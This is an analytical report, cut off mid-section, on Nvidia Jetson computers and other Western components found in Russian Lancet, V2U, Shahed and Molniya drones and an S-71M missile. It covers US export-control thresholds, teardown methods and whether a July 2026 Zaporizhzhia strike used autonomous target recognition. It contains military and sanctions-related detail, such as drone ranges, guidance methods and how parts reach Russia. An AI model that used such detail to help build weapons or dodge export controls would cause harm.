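# Nvidia modules and other Western chips in Russian attack drones

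## The drones, the Nvidia module and the export rules

Ukrainian investigators have found small computers made by the American company Nvidia in several types of downed Russian attack drones. The computer, called the Jetson, is a civilian product for robots and smart cameras. It can run image-recognition software on a drone with no link to an operator. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists the Molniya, the V2U and the Shahed-136 among the weapons that carry it. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026), a notice from the military intelligence agency usually known as HUR, adds a cruise missile. An older Jetson was found in the Lancet in 2023.

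Coverage of these finds tends to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a Jetson was in the weapon, that it guided the weapon, and that it picked the target without a person. A legible marking on a circuit board is enough to show that the part was there. Showing that it guided the weapon requires the software or a good record of the flight. Ruling out a human choice of target requires knowing what the operator did before and after launch.

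### The weapons

The Lancet is a loitering munition, an armed drone that can circle while its crew looks for a target and then destroys itself by flying into the target. ZALA Aero, a subsidiary of the Kalashnikov group, makes it. The Lancet-3 weighs 12 kg and can stay in the air for 40 minutes, according to Army Recognition. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* gives a warhead of 1 to 3 kg, a range of roughly 40 km and a top speed of 80 to 110 km/h. The range and speed figures come from the maker's advertising. A crew of two launches the drone from a catapult, and an operator on the ground finds the target through the nose camera. The export version, the Lancet-E, has a range of 70 to 80 km, according to Army Technology.

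The Shahed-136 is much bigger and does a different job. It is a one-way attack drone, which flies to a target, usually along a programmed route, and explodes there. Iran designed it, and Russia now builds it as the Geran-2. *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an airframe 3.5 m long with a wingspan of 2.5 m, a 50-horsepower piston engine and, at first, a 54 kg warhead. Later versions carry 90 kg or more. Hayes (2025) gives a reported maximum range of 2,000 km in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, a report written jointly with Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in the field and traces their parts. The early Gerans could not communicate after launch. They followed satellite signals and used motion sensors to stay near the route when the signal failed.

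The V2U is closer to the Lancet in size. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* gives it a wingspan of 1.2 m, a payload of up to 3.5 kg, a cruising speed of 60 km/h and a flight time of up to an hour. That would give it a range of about 60 km. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov has offered two estimates, 40 to 60 km and 80 km, and the lower one fits these figures. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) collects his estimates and mentions a petrol-driven variant that may reach 100 km or more. The V2U carries a Ukrainian SIM card so that an operator can fly it by its camera over the mobile phone network. According to HUR, it can also navigate and find its target by itself.

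The Molniya is a small, cheap fixed-wing drone that a pilot normally steers through its camera. Ukrainian specialists believe a Molniya made the final choice of target in a strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

### What jamming does to them

All four weapons normally depend on external signals. A drone on a programmed route uses satellite signals to find its position. A drone under manual control needs a radio link that carries video to the operator and commands back to the drone. Jamming drowns out these signals with noise, while spoofing replaces the satellite signal with a false one, sending the drone to the wrong place. Early in 2026 a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed that electronic warfare neutralised nearly half of the Gerans launched in some night attacks.

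Russia has countered jamming of the Geran mainly by fitting better antennas. An antenna can cancel interference from one fewer direction than it has elements, so four elements can deal with three jammers. According to CSIS, the number of elements on the Geran rose from four on the original Iranian receiver to sixteen in 2025. Each increase helped until Ukrainian jamming improved.

A camera and a computer can also help a drone cope with jamming, because neither needs a signal that an enemy can block. Onboard software can work out the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. It can also do terminal guidance, which means steering the drone as it closes on its target. Losing the control link harms a Lancet most at this stage. Kyiv Post's *What is the Lancet?* reports that Ukrainian jammers disabled Lancets by cutting the control signal, and that Russia claims to have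 added AI in response. In the V2U, HUR found only one satellite-positioning module and took this as a probable sign that the designers had given up on satellite navigation, according to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* (GUR is another spelling of HUR).

A computer found in the wreckage may, however, have been used for something other than onboard vision. Since 2025 nearly all Gerans have carried a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, as part of a module that sends back flight data over mobile networks. From the summer of 2025 Russia also fitted Gerans with radios that relay signals from drone to drone, letting a distant operator watch live video and steer. A Geran with a camera and a small computer may therefore have had a human pilot.

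### The Jetson

A Jetson is a single small board with a processor, a graphics unit and memory. Ukrainian specialists found Jetsons of the Orin generation in the Molniya, the V2U and the Shahed-136. *Drones autónomos Nvidia IA* (Blanco, 2026) describes a Jetson Orin as a board of 69.6 by 45 mm, smaller than a bank card, with eight processor cores and a speed of up to 100 trillion operations per second. Those figures match Nvidia's Orin NX 16GB. Image recognition requires a huge number of identical multiplications, and the graphics unit does most of them because it can carry out many at once.

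On an electric drone, every watt the computer uses shortens flight time. The distributor Arrow's *Jetson AGX Xavier Developer Kit* page advertises that the AGX Xavier, an older and larger Jetson, runs on less than 30 watts. A data-centre AI chip draws several hundred. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives a price of $249 for the Orin module and lists developers and students as the intended buyers. That is the price of the Orin Nano kit, the cheapest product in the range, which is a module mounted on a board with ordinary sockets. HUR logged this kit from a Geran-2 in War & Sanctions' *Computer module NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit* (2025), an entry in its public database of foreign parts. At least some of the modules Russia uses are therefore the version meant for developers and students.

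Other customers build warehouse robots, inspection cameras and farm machinery. Russia was once an ordinary market, and Arrow's page still mentions a regional version of the Xavier kit for the European Union, Britain, Israel and Russia. Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022 (Jackson, 2026, *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*).

People call both the Jetson and Nvidia's data-centre products "AI chips", but they have very different uses. Engineers train an image-recognition program by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until it gives the right labels. This takes a lot of computing, though far less than training a large language model, for which companies connect thousands of data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H200. A Lancet is too small to carry an H200 server, but the trained image-recognition program can be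 compact, and running it on one camera frame after another takes much less computing than training it. The Jetson does this work, though it would be impractical for training a frontier language model.

### The AI-chip rules, with a worked example

Export controls forbid sending listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, without a government licence. Commentators often confuse two sets of American controls when a Jetson is found in a Russian weapon. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs both.

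The AI-chip rules date from October 2022 and aim mainly at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the Federal Register (2023) that China wants advanced chips for AI models that would help it overtake the American and allied armed forces. The bureau's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November. It restricts Chinese companies' access to rented computing power in data centres abroad. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion (the passing of lawfully sold goods to a forbidden buyer or use). The AI-chip rules also cover exports to Russia, but they apply only to fast chips.

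The measure of speed is total processing performance. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula: twice the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers involved, added up over all the processing units on the chip. Data sheets already count one multiply-and-add as two operations, so in practice the sum is simpler:

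total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The score includes bit length so that a maker can't make a chip look slower by quoting its speed for a different kind of arithmetic. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, the same as one that does 300 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers.

The Orin NX 16GB's advertised 100 trillion operations per second use 8-bit numbers, which would give a score of 100 × 8 = 800. That score is too high because Nvidia's headline figures usually include a "sparsity" bonus, which the rule excludes. Many programs contain a lot of zeros, and Nvidia's chips can skip some of the multiplications by zero, which doubles the speed on paper. Without the bonus, the module does about 50 trillion operations per second and scores 400.

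The main threshold is 4,800. The table puts the module next to the other numbers in the American rules.

| | Total processing performance |
|---|---|
| Orin NX 16GB, without the sparsity bonus | 400 |
| Orin NX 16GB, at the advertised speed | 800 |
| Lowest level at which the rules can reach a data-centre chip | 1,600 |
| Level at which they reach any chip, whatever its market | 4,800 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review of sales to China | 21,000 |
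| Rented computing power that triggers the November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 |

The ceiling of 21,000 comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened a path for selling the H200 and its equivalents to China. The last figure, from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is a total for a whole data centre or a group of linked ones. Reaching that total would take 15,000 Orin NX modules at their advertised speed.

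So the module falls short by a factor of six on the least favourable reading, and of twelve on the correct one. It would be exempt anyway, because below 4,800 the rules exclude chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. These thresholds are from the February 2025 text. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 rule covers remote access, the five added countries, the duties of chip factories and the repeal of an earlier worldwide scheme, and includes no change to the thresholds.

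It follows that a Jetson in a Geran-2 is no evidence that smugglers beat the AI-chip rules. Those rules never applied to it.

### The Russia rules and the Common High Priority List

The controls that apply are those the Commerce Department imposed in February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion, and has widened since. They depend on where a chip is going, regardless of its speed. With narrow exceptions, anything on the American control list needs a licence to go to Russia, as do many everyday goods that the rules identify by customs code.

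Jetsons are in one of the milder categories on the control list. In *Jetson ECCN codes*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, christopher.wallwork asked how to classify the AGX Xavier Industrial and was told 5A992.c, a category for mass-market products that contain encryption. A product built around a chip fast enough for the AI-chip rules would be 5A992.z, but the bureau's text bars the .z label for chips that the data-centre exemption excludes from those rules. The Orin modules probably share the older module's code, although a buyer would have to check each part number. Nvidia publishes a lookup tool for this, but warns that it doesn't guarantee the classifications and that users remain responsible for complying with the law.

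The exact code makes little difference for Russia. Even if a Jetson belonged in EAR99, the residual class for low-technology consumer goods, an exporter could not freely sell it there. EAR99 goods can go to most of the world without a licence, but Hayes lists exceptions for embargoed countries, end-users of concern and prohibited end-uses. A sale to a Russian drone factory falls under these exceptions, and ZALA Aero is also under US sanctions. The controls apply abroad too, so a trader in a third country who re-exports an American module to Russia needs a licence, just as an exporter in California does. The difficulty is that the trader can usually buy the module lawfully in the first place.

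The European Union's own Russia sanctions ban the sale of listed technology; the eighteenth package came in July 2025. For unlisted goods, a catch-all clause in the EU's general export regulation lets governments require a licence when, for example, a part is for military use in a country under an arms embargo. CAR considers the clause too narrow for parts with many uses, because it depends on where the end-user is and is poorly suited to buyers who declare a civilian purpose and then change it.

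The US, the EU, the UK and Japan added the Common High Priority List to deal with goods of this kind. The February 2024 version names 50 customs categories of goods that Russia most needs for weapons. Tier 1 covers integrated circuits, which Russia can hardly make for itself, and the lower tiers cover other electronics, mechanical parts and machine tools. The list shows exporters, banks and customs officers which shipments to check closely. It does not itself ban exports, but regulators can attach licence requirements to the same customs codes.

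The Common High Priority List is a good guide to the parts used in these weapons. CAR compared it with the parts its investigators had documented in Shahed-type drones, a Russian cruise missile and a North Korean ballistic missile, and fewer than 10 per cent of those parts fell outside the list. More than a quarter of the Shahed parts were in Tier 1. But the list uses customs codes, which identify the type of product and not its end user, so a box of Jetson modules bound for a drone workshop can carry the same code as one bound for a maker of warehouse robots.

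## What investigators found in the wreckage

Investigators have to examine a recovered weapon to show that a module ended up in it, because customs paperwork cannot show this. They open the weapon and read the markings on its parts, a process known as a teardown.

### From wreck to evidence

CAR describes its procedure in its report with Hayes. Its field teams, which have worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018, photograph a weapon and its components where they find them, record the markings and enter the results in a database called iTrace. They also try to establish the chain of custody, meaning who held each part between the factory and the weapon. The record has to cover the time after the crash too, because if nobody noted who carried a box of circuit boards from the field to the laboratory, a sceptic can reasonably ask whether all the boards came from the same drone.

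A chip's marking usually combines the maker's name or logo, a type number and a code for the batch or date. On a transistor, the marking may be legible only under a microscope, according to Oshuev and Berdnyk's *Ukraine war* (2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW. *Foreign components in weapons*, the component list in HUR's public War & Sanctions database, includes a chip from a Russian RM-48U missile with "#225" in its marking. HUR dates the chip to the 25th week of 2022, but if that is the date code, its year has only one digit, so it would also fit 2012. An examiner would need other evidence to choose between the two, such as the year the maker introduced the part.

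Once they know the batch, investigators can ask the manufacturer who bought it. CAR sent more than 1,500 such requests between February 2022 and April 2025. Its published photographs don't show the markings unique to a part. Many small components have no serial number, so the manufacturer can at best name the buyers of a whole batch. A Jetson normally has a serial number on a label, which should make it easier to trace than a transistor, but Jackson points out that few people have publicly tried to trace the modules in these weapons.

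### What can go wrong

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) can examine only some of the wreckage, which varies widely in condition, and it warns that its figures do not represent all the weapons used in the war. A drone that explodes on its target presumably leaves fewer circuit boards with readable markings than one that jamming brings down in a field, so teardowns probably over-represent drones that failed. CAR could not assign a country to about a quarter of the components it sampled from Russian drones.

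Some markings are destroyed deliberately, others by fire. Vlasiuk, Ukraine's presidential envoy for sanctions, writes in *Western-made parts keep ending up in Russian and Iranian weapons* that the deliberate destruction has become more noticeable over the past year. Some of the photographs Faragasso reviewed show an earlier, cruder method, with tape covering the maker's logo on the Lancet's Czech motor.

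A legible brand name may also be false. CAR has confirmed with brand owners that some of the parts it documented were counterfeit. Bosch told Oshuev and Berdnyk that a fuel pump from a Geran-3, which HUR had listed under Bosch's name, was "not a Bosch product", though it acknowledged a push-button switch from a Shahed-136. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, sent photographs of Geran-2 parts to their presumed makers. REMA Group and Diotec Semiconductor replied that the parts were not theirs, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Almost Entirely Assembled from Western Components*. Companies have a reason to disown parts found in Russian drones, so a denial is inconclusive and is weaker evidence than an admission.

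Even a genuine brand does not reliably show where a part comes from. Many chip companies, including Nvidia, design their chips but pay factories in other countries to make them. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports from HUR's teardown that the V2U's modem has a Russian label but Chinese components. When HUR or CAR calls a component American, this usually means that its brand belongs to a company headquartered in the United States.

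### The Nvidia finds

Apart from the Molniya modules, four Nvidia finds have enough published detail to compare.

| Weapon | Module | Made public | Finder | Basis of the identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 | Jetson TX2 | March 2023 | Ukrainian military | Photographs of an opened drone |
| V2U | Jetson Orin, version not stated, in a Leetop A203 | June 2025 | HUR | HUR's published parts list |
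| Shahed-136 MS001 | Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit | June 2025 | Serhii Beskrestnov, then HUR | Photographs and a database record with the product name |
| S-71M Monochrome (cruise missile) | Jetson Orin NX 16GB | August 2026 | HUR | Chip marking |

The Lancet identification is the oldest. In March 2023 the Ukrainian military displayed the insides of a captured Lancet, and Ukrainian media reported that they included a Jetson TX2. Faragasso, of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, later compiled a list of the Lancet's foreign parts from images of captured Lancets. Faragasso never handled the drone, so the list isn't a second examination. HUR's database does have an Nvidia record for the Lancet. Faragasso also reports a Jetson in the M5, a Russian reconnaissance drone, but the source is the manufacturer's catalogue, not a wreck.

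HUR published its V2U teardown on 9 June 2025. It identified the drone's computer as a Leetop A203, a small Chinese machine with a Jetson Orin as its central processor, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine exposes Russian V2U drone tech and supply chain*. Some later coverage, including TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer*, names a Leetop A603 instead. This is probably a mistake in secondary reporting, since Militarnyi also gives A203 from HUR's own statement. The discrepancy doesn't affect the Nvidia finding, but anyone tracing the computer through Leetop would need the right model.

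On 19 June 2025, the radio specialist Beskrestnov released photographs of a Shahed with a camera, a radio modem and a Jetson Orin, according to UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor*. Eight days later, HUR described what is probably the same drone, which Ukrainian forces had shot down in Sumy Oblast that month. Khrystoforov also lists an infrared camera and an improved Iranian-made satellite receiver in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*. HUR's entry includes a photograph of the module and its exact product name, but no production date.

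Sources disagree about who built this drone. A Ukrainian military Telegram channel concluded from photographs that it was an original Iranian Shahed-136, which would suggest that Iran had resumed deliveries of complete drones, the first since 2023. HUR lists it as "Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001", a label that fits either origin. The drone's origin matters for sanctions policy because, if a factory in Iran installed the Jetson, the module may have evaded the controls on Iran rather than those on Russia.

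The chip in the module from the air-launched S-71M missile is marked TE980M-A1, which HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* matches to the Orin NX 16GB. This identification is firmer than the V2U's because others can check the marking against Nvidia's products. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (HUR) announced the find on 12 August 2026, together with 35 newly published components. These include items from other weapons, such as parts of a radar-seeking device from a Geran-2, a camera from a jet-powered Geran-4 and parts of the homing system of a Kinzhal ballistic missile. HUR gave no production date for the Nvidia module and said only that it may indicate the use of AI.

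All four finds come from Ukrainian sources, and HUR ended its announcement about the missile with a call for tighter sanctions. Nvidia's replies give some reassurance that the parts are real. When asked about the Shahed, the company told Tom's Hardware that Orin modules are consumer-grade products and "not available in Russia", but did not dispute the identification (*Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*). In August 2026 Nvidia confirmed to the New York Times that modules photographed in recovered drones were Jetson Orins, according to Jackson. The newspaper's investigation centred on the Molniya, so the confirmation doesn't necessarily cover the four weapons in the table.

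### What HUR's nine records count

HUR's database held 6,377 component records and 214 weapon entries on 13 November 2026, according to War & Sanctions. Jackson searched it for Nvidia as the manufacturer and found nine records. They cover Zala reconnaissance drones, the Zala T-20 and a drone called the Klyn, as well as the Lancet, the V2U, the Shahed-136 and the S-71M. Most of the records are for Jetson modules or their processors.

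The number nine has since appeared in coverage of an investigation by the Finnish public broadcaster Yle. AIAIAI.FYI's *Yle probe finds 300+ firms shipped $108 million of Nvidia chips* (2026) refers to nine Nvidia components that "turned up in drones and cruise missiles", which readers could easily take to mean nine physical parts. Jackson is more careful and warns that the records are not a count of weapons.

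Each record describes a component that HUR has documented in a given type of weapon. It lists the marking, the maker, the maker's home country and, for some parts, the production date. It does not list the number of wrecks in which examiners found the component, so one record could represent a single drone or several hundred. Records can also overlap. Two of the 114 records for the RM-48U missile describe a Texas Instruments microcontroller with the same marking. Nine Nvidia records could therefore cover fewer than nine distinct products but come from many more than nine weapons.

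The database grew from 5,816 records in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*, to 6,107 at the end of September. Some of that growth comes from HUR's specialists examining more wrecks, so a rise in Nvidia records would not by itself show that Russia was using more Nvidia modules.

### CAR's sample of Shahed drones

CAR counts physical components, so its figures are better for calculating proportions. Between 2022 and 2024, its teams documented nearly 2,000 components in 20 drones of the Shahed-136 pattern, including both Iranian and Russian versions. They identified the brand of more than 1,400. All but 15 of these came from companies headquartered in 13 countries other than Russia and Iran.

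Fewer than 600 components had no identifiable brand. Even if all of them were Russian or Iranian, brands from other countries would still make up roughly 70 per cent of the sample. CAR examined only twenty drones and did not pick them at random. By an outside estimate that CAR cites, one Russian factory built at least 4,700 between January and August 2024. But the majority from other countries is so large that a bigger sample would be unlikely to overturn it.

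The same sample is much less informative about rare parts. If one Shahed in fifty carried a Jetson, a random sample of twenty drones would include no Jetsons about two times in three. CAR's sample also ends in 2024, before investigators first found a Jetson in a Shahed.

CAR's account of its work in Ukraine mentions neither Nvidia components nor the Lancet, and the organisation does not appear to have published a find of either elsewhere. So the Nvidia evidence, unlike the evidence for much of the Shahed's ordinary electronics, has not been confirmed by a foreign field team that examined the wreckage itself.

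### The ordinary parts

Nvidia accounts for nine records in HUR's database, or about one in 700. Most of the others are for components of the kind found in any household appliance or car. OCCRP's journalists identified hundreds of parts in the Geran-2, only a few dozen of them Russian. About 20 European companies make more than a hundred of the parts, including microchips, diodes and antennas.

Oshuev and Berdnyk found 137 entries for German components in HUR's database, more than half of them from drones. Infineon, a Bavarian chipmaker, accounts for 58, mostly transistors. Each entry can represent many parts. HUR told them that the control system of every Geran from the Geran-2 onward contains between eight and twelve German-made transistors. In August 2025 a senior HUR officer had put Russia's production target at 40,000 Geran-2s a year, which together would contain 320,000 to 480,000 of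 these transistors. Their article opens by stating that hundreds of thousands of German parts "have been found" in Russian drones, but that figure is an estimate based on a production target, not a count of recovered parts.

The V2U's other parts are also unremarkable. It has a Sony image sensor and an Intel wireless card, which provides Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, according to SMG Conferences' *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on NVIDIA, Sony, Intel components*. The engine, power supply and servos that move the control surfaces are Chinese. China's share of the Shahed's components has been growing too. A HUR representative told Oshuev and Berdnyk that American components made up as much as 80 per cent of some versions in 2023, and that up to 60 per cent now come from China.

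On 16 March 2026 Ukrainian air defences shot down a Lancet over central Kyiv, and its debris fell near the Monument of Independence. Vlasiuk reports around 50 foreign components in the wreckage, from countries including Switzerland, Italy, Japan and South Korea, but names no Nvidia part. This Lancet is therefore not evidence that the 2026 version still carries a Jetson.

How often a part is found is a poor measure of its importance. A Geran needs the transistors in its control system to fly. Jetsons are rare, and a Geran can fly its programmed route without one, as most presumably do, but the module gives the drone image recognition.

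### Parts newer than the controls

Some of the components in Russian weapons may have been in Russian warehouses before the controls began in February 2022. German customs told the arms company Rheinmetall in January 2024 that fuel pumps from its subsidiary Pierburg had reached Russia, and the pumps dated from July 2020. The TX2 module in the Lancet could also be old stock, since Nvidia launched that model in 2017 and the module's production date is not public.

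The launch dates are enough to show, without date codes, that the Orin modules were sold after the American export controls took effect. Nvidia put its first Orin product on sale in March 2022, a month after the controls began, and the versions in the Shahed and the S-71M came out in 2023. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* points out that the missile's module came out the year after Nvidia left the Russian market, so it must have arrived by some other route.

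Finding a recently made part in the wreckage does not prove that its maker or first seller broke the law. Nvidia responded to the missile find by saying that many resellers offer used Jetsons. A module could have spent a year in a robot in a third country before anyone sent it to Russia.

Date codes do, however, show how quickly new parts can reach a weapon. CAR found that a Shahed-136 recovered on 22 April 2023 contained a voltage converter made by a Chinese company between 9 and 15 January that year, about fourteen weeks earlier. The Lancet shot down over Kyiv contained a transformer made by the American company Bel Fuse in November 2024, more than two and a half years after the controls began.

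## What the module does in flight

Published reports describe three possible uses for a Jetson on a drone: working out where the drone is, recognising objects on the ground, and keeping the drone pointed at a target during terminal guidance. One board can do all three in a single flight. The Molniya is the only weapon whose software Ukrainian investigators say they have read. For the others, the module's use is inferred from the parts around it.

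### Navigation, recognition and target lock

A drone that navigates by camera carries pictures of the ground along its route. The software picks out landmarks in the live image, such as a bend in a river, and searches the stored pictures for the same pattern. A match gives the drone's position. Between matches the drone relies on motion sensors, whose errors build up, so it can drift off course when fog, darkness or fresh snow prevents a match. The technique long predates the Jetson, and American Tomahawk missiles used a version of it in the 1991 Gulf War. It doesn't involve choosing a target, so a drone that uses its Jetson only for navigation still flies to a destination that a person chose.

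The module needs a trained program to recognize objects. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as examples of categories that such a program can learn. In flight, the program marks the areas of each camera frame that might contain an object and scores how well each one fits a category. The designers set the minimum score for the drone to act on. Lowering it makes the drone miss fewer real targets but mistake more other things for targets. Depending on the design, the software can respond to a match by drawing a box on a pilot's screen or by steering the drone into the object.

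Holding a target, often called target lock, is simpler. A pilot marks an object on the screen, and the software finds the same patch of the picture in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. It doesn't have to identify the object. If jamming cuts the link in the last seconds, the drone keeps flying towards that object. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian news outlet's summary of the investigation, this was until recently the only way either army used machine vision on a large scale.

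| Weapon | Evidence of what the module does | Link to an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Russian claims of added AI; no published software | Radio, with live video |
| V2U | HUR's assessment, based on the parts | Mobile phone network |
| Shahed-136 MS001 | Officials' assessments, based on the parts | Radio modem |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | Terrain images and recognition code that investigators say they read | None found |
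| S-71M Monochrome | None beyond the module's presence | Not published |

The S-71M is the clearest case in which the hardware is known but its function is not. A cruise missile could use a Jetson to match terrain, to recognise its target at the end of the flight, or both, and HUR has not said which. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reads a production date of March 2025 from the markings HUR published, which is useful for tracing the module but does not show what it did in the missile.

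### The Lancet's operators

ZALA Aero advertised the Lancet in 2019 as able to find and hit a target by itself. The discovery of a Jetson TX2 in 2023 made the claim look more credible, because a TX2 is fast enough to run a recognition program. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that AI modules for target recognition and terminal guidance became common in Russian drones in the war's first years.

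The evidence of how crews used the Lancet fits target lock much better than autonomous target selection. The operator often starts from a target that a separate reconnaissance drone has found. Jamming the control signal disabled Lancets, but it should not have stopped a drone that could pick a target alone. Russia's claim that it added AI in response is plausible, but the problem to solve was losing the link during the final approach, and target lock solves that while the operator still chooses the target.

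This evidence doesn't prove that every Lancet since has needed an operator. A software update could add target selection without any change to the hardware, so a teardown might not reveal it. The Lancet that fell in central Kyiv in March 2026 was also farther from Russian territory than the weapon's published ranges, so the older evidence about crews may not apply to that flight.

### The V2U and the MS001

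HUR concluded from the V2U's parts that the drone can navigate and find a target by itself, but those parts include a modem and SIM card through which an operator can fly it. Some later accounts leave out the modem. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), a machine-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a drone that attacks without any communication channel and has already struck groups of people, including at markets. Those attacks may well have happened, but a person watching the video over the phone network could have chosen the victims, and the entry gives no evidence to rule that out. Frontliner, which reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U on the Pokrovsk front in October 2025, also describes the drone as selecting its own targets. Neither account cites recovered software or a flight record.

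Major General Vladyslav Klochkov of the Ukrainian army went further about the MS001, the Shahed with a Jetson that Ukrainian forces shot down in June 2025. Tom's Hardware quotes him describing it as a "digital predator" that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands" and can identify targets without coordinates. The drone had the cameras and the computer for this. It also had an improved satellite receiver, which is useful mainly to a drone that follows coordinates, and a radio modem, through which an operator could have sent commands. Both might have been backups, but the parts are equally consistent with a Shahed that a person steers by video and that uses its Jetson to hold the target when the link fails.

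Frontliner also says the jet-powered Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, finds and strikes targets on its own. The camera shown in HUR's published material on the Geran-4 is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The evidence about the Molniya is better because some of the drones failed to explode. Ukrainian officials say Russia began testing AI-guided Molniyas against the city of Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. The drones came in waves, and local air defence officials told Kramer that they were aimed at pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, and at military recruitment centres. Kramer found no clear reason for the choice of targets. Meduza reports that Ukrainian specialists had already recovered wreckage with a camera and a small computer but no antenna before the fatal attack.

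On 6 July about six Molniyas flew towards the city together, none of them transmitting. Their operators had programmed one to fly to a particular gas station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

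The Nvidia modules and the missing antennas first led air defence commanders to suspect autonomy. The lack of antennas and the radio silence show only that nobody was flying the drones by radio. A drone flying to fixed coordinates can also be silent, and so can one piloted through a fibre-optic cable, although a cable drone would normally leave a spool in the wreckage. The camera also suggests autonomy, because a camera that cannot send its pictures anywhere is of little use unless an onboard computer processes them.

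Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the Nvidia module was not encrypted. They could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and they examined code that showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI, but the code is surely better proof, since the same module could have been used only for navigation.

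Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. The officials showed the New York Times the debris of two AI-guided drones, and its reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and Ukraine has not published the code. The accounts also differ on which module the investigators read. Kramer refers to the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" and Tom's Hardware to modules from both this attack and intact test drones, while The Insider says the Nvidia modules were found in other drones. Because the group had about six aircraft, the readable module from the attack may not have come from the drone that hit the wall. The case for autonomy is therefore strong for this type of drone but somewhat weaker for the one that hit the wall.

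Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed Jetson Orins, but it could not confirm how the drones used them. In its statement to Kramer, the company stressed the module's "beneficial applications" for students, developers and young companies. According to The Insider, Nvidia added that it cannot track each unit after sale.

### What "chose its own target" means

People made most of the decisions in this attack. Russian operators chose the city and the gas station. Engineers had already chosen propane tanks as a type of target and trained the program to find them. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the result to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The computer only had to identify which object in front of the camera was a propane tank and steer at it.

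That is still enough to make the Molniya an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The person who launches it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. If the drone had a human in the loop, someone who must confirm the target before it strikes, that person would have looked at the tank and anyone standing next to it. The Molniya's operators could not see the target or call the drone back.

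The drone in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) was heading for the station and hit a building first. The computer did not select the three people who died, though the headline is easy to misread that way. A drone flying to fixed coordinates, or one with a careless pilot, could have the same accident. The deaths are therefore better evidence that a drone can fail at something as basic as avoiding a wall, with nobody watching who might have corrected it, than that recognition software confuses civilians with targets.

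### Ukraine's own tests and the question of a "first"

Bondar called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also limits its claim to Russia, describing the deaths as the first "Russian-inflicted" ones without a human in the loop. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, an article for the Canadian peace group PeaceQuest, suggests more broadly that nobody had previously documented a fully autonomous weapon picking its target in this war.

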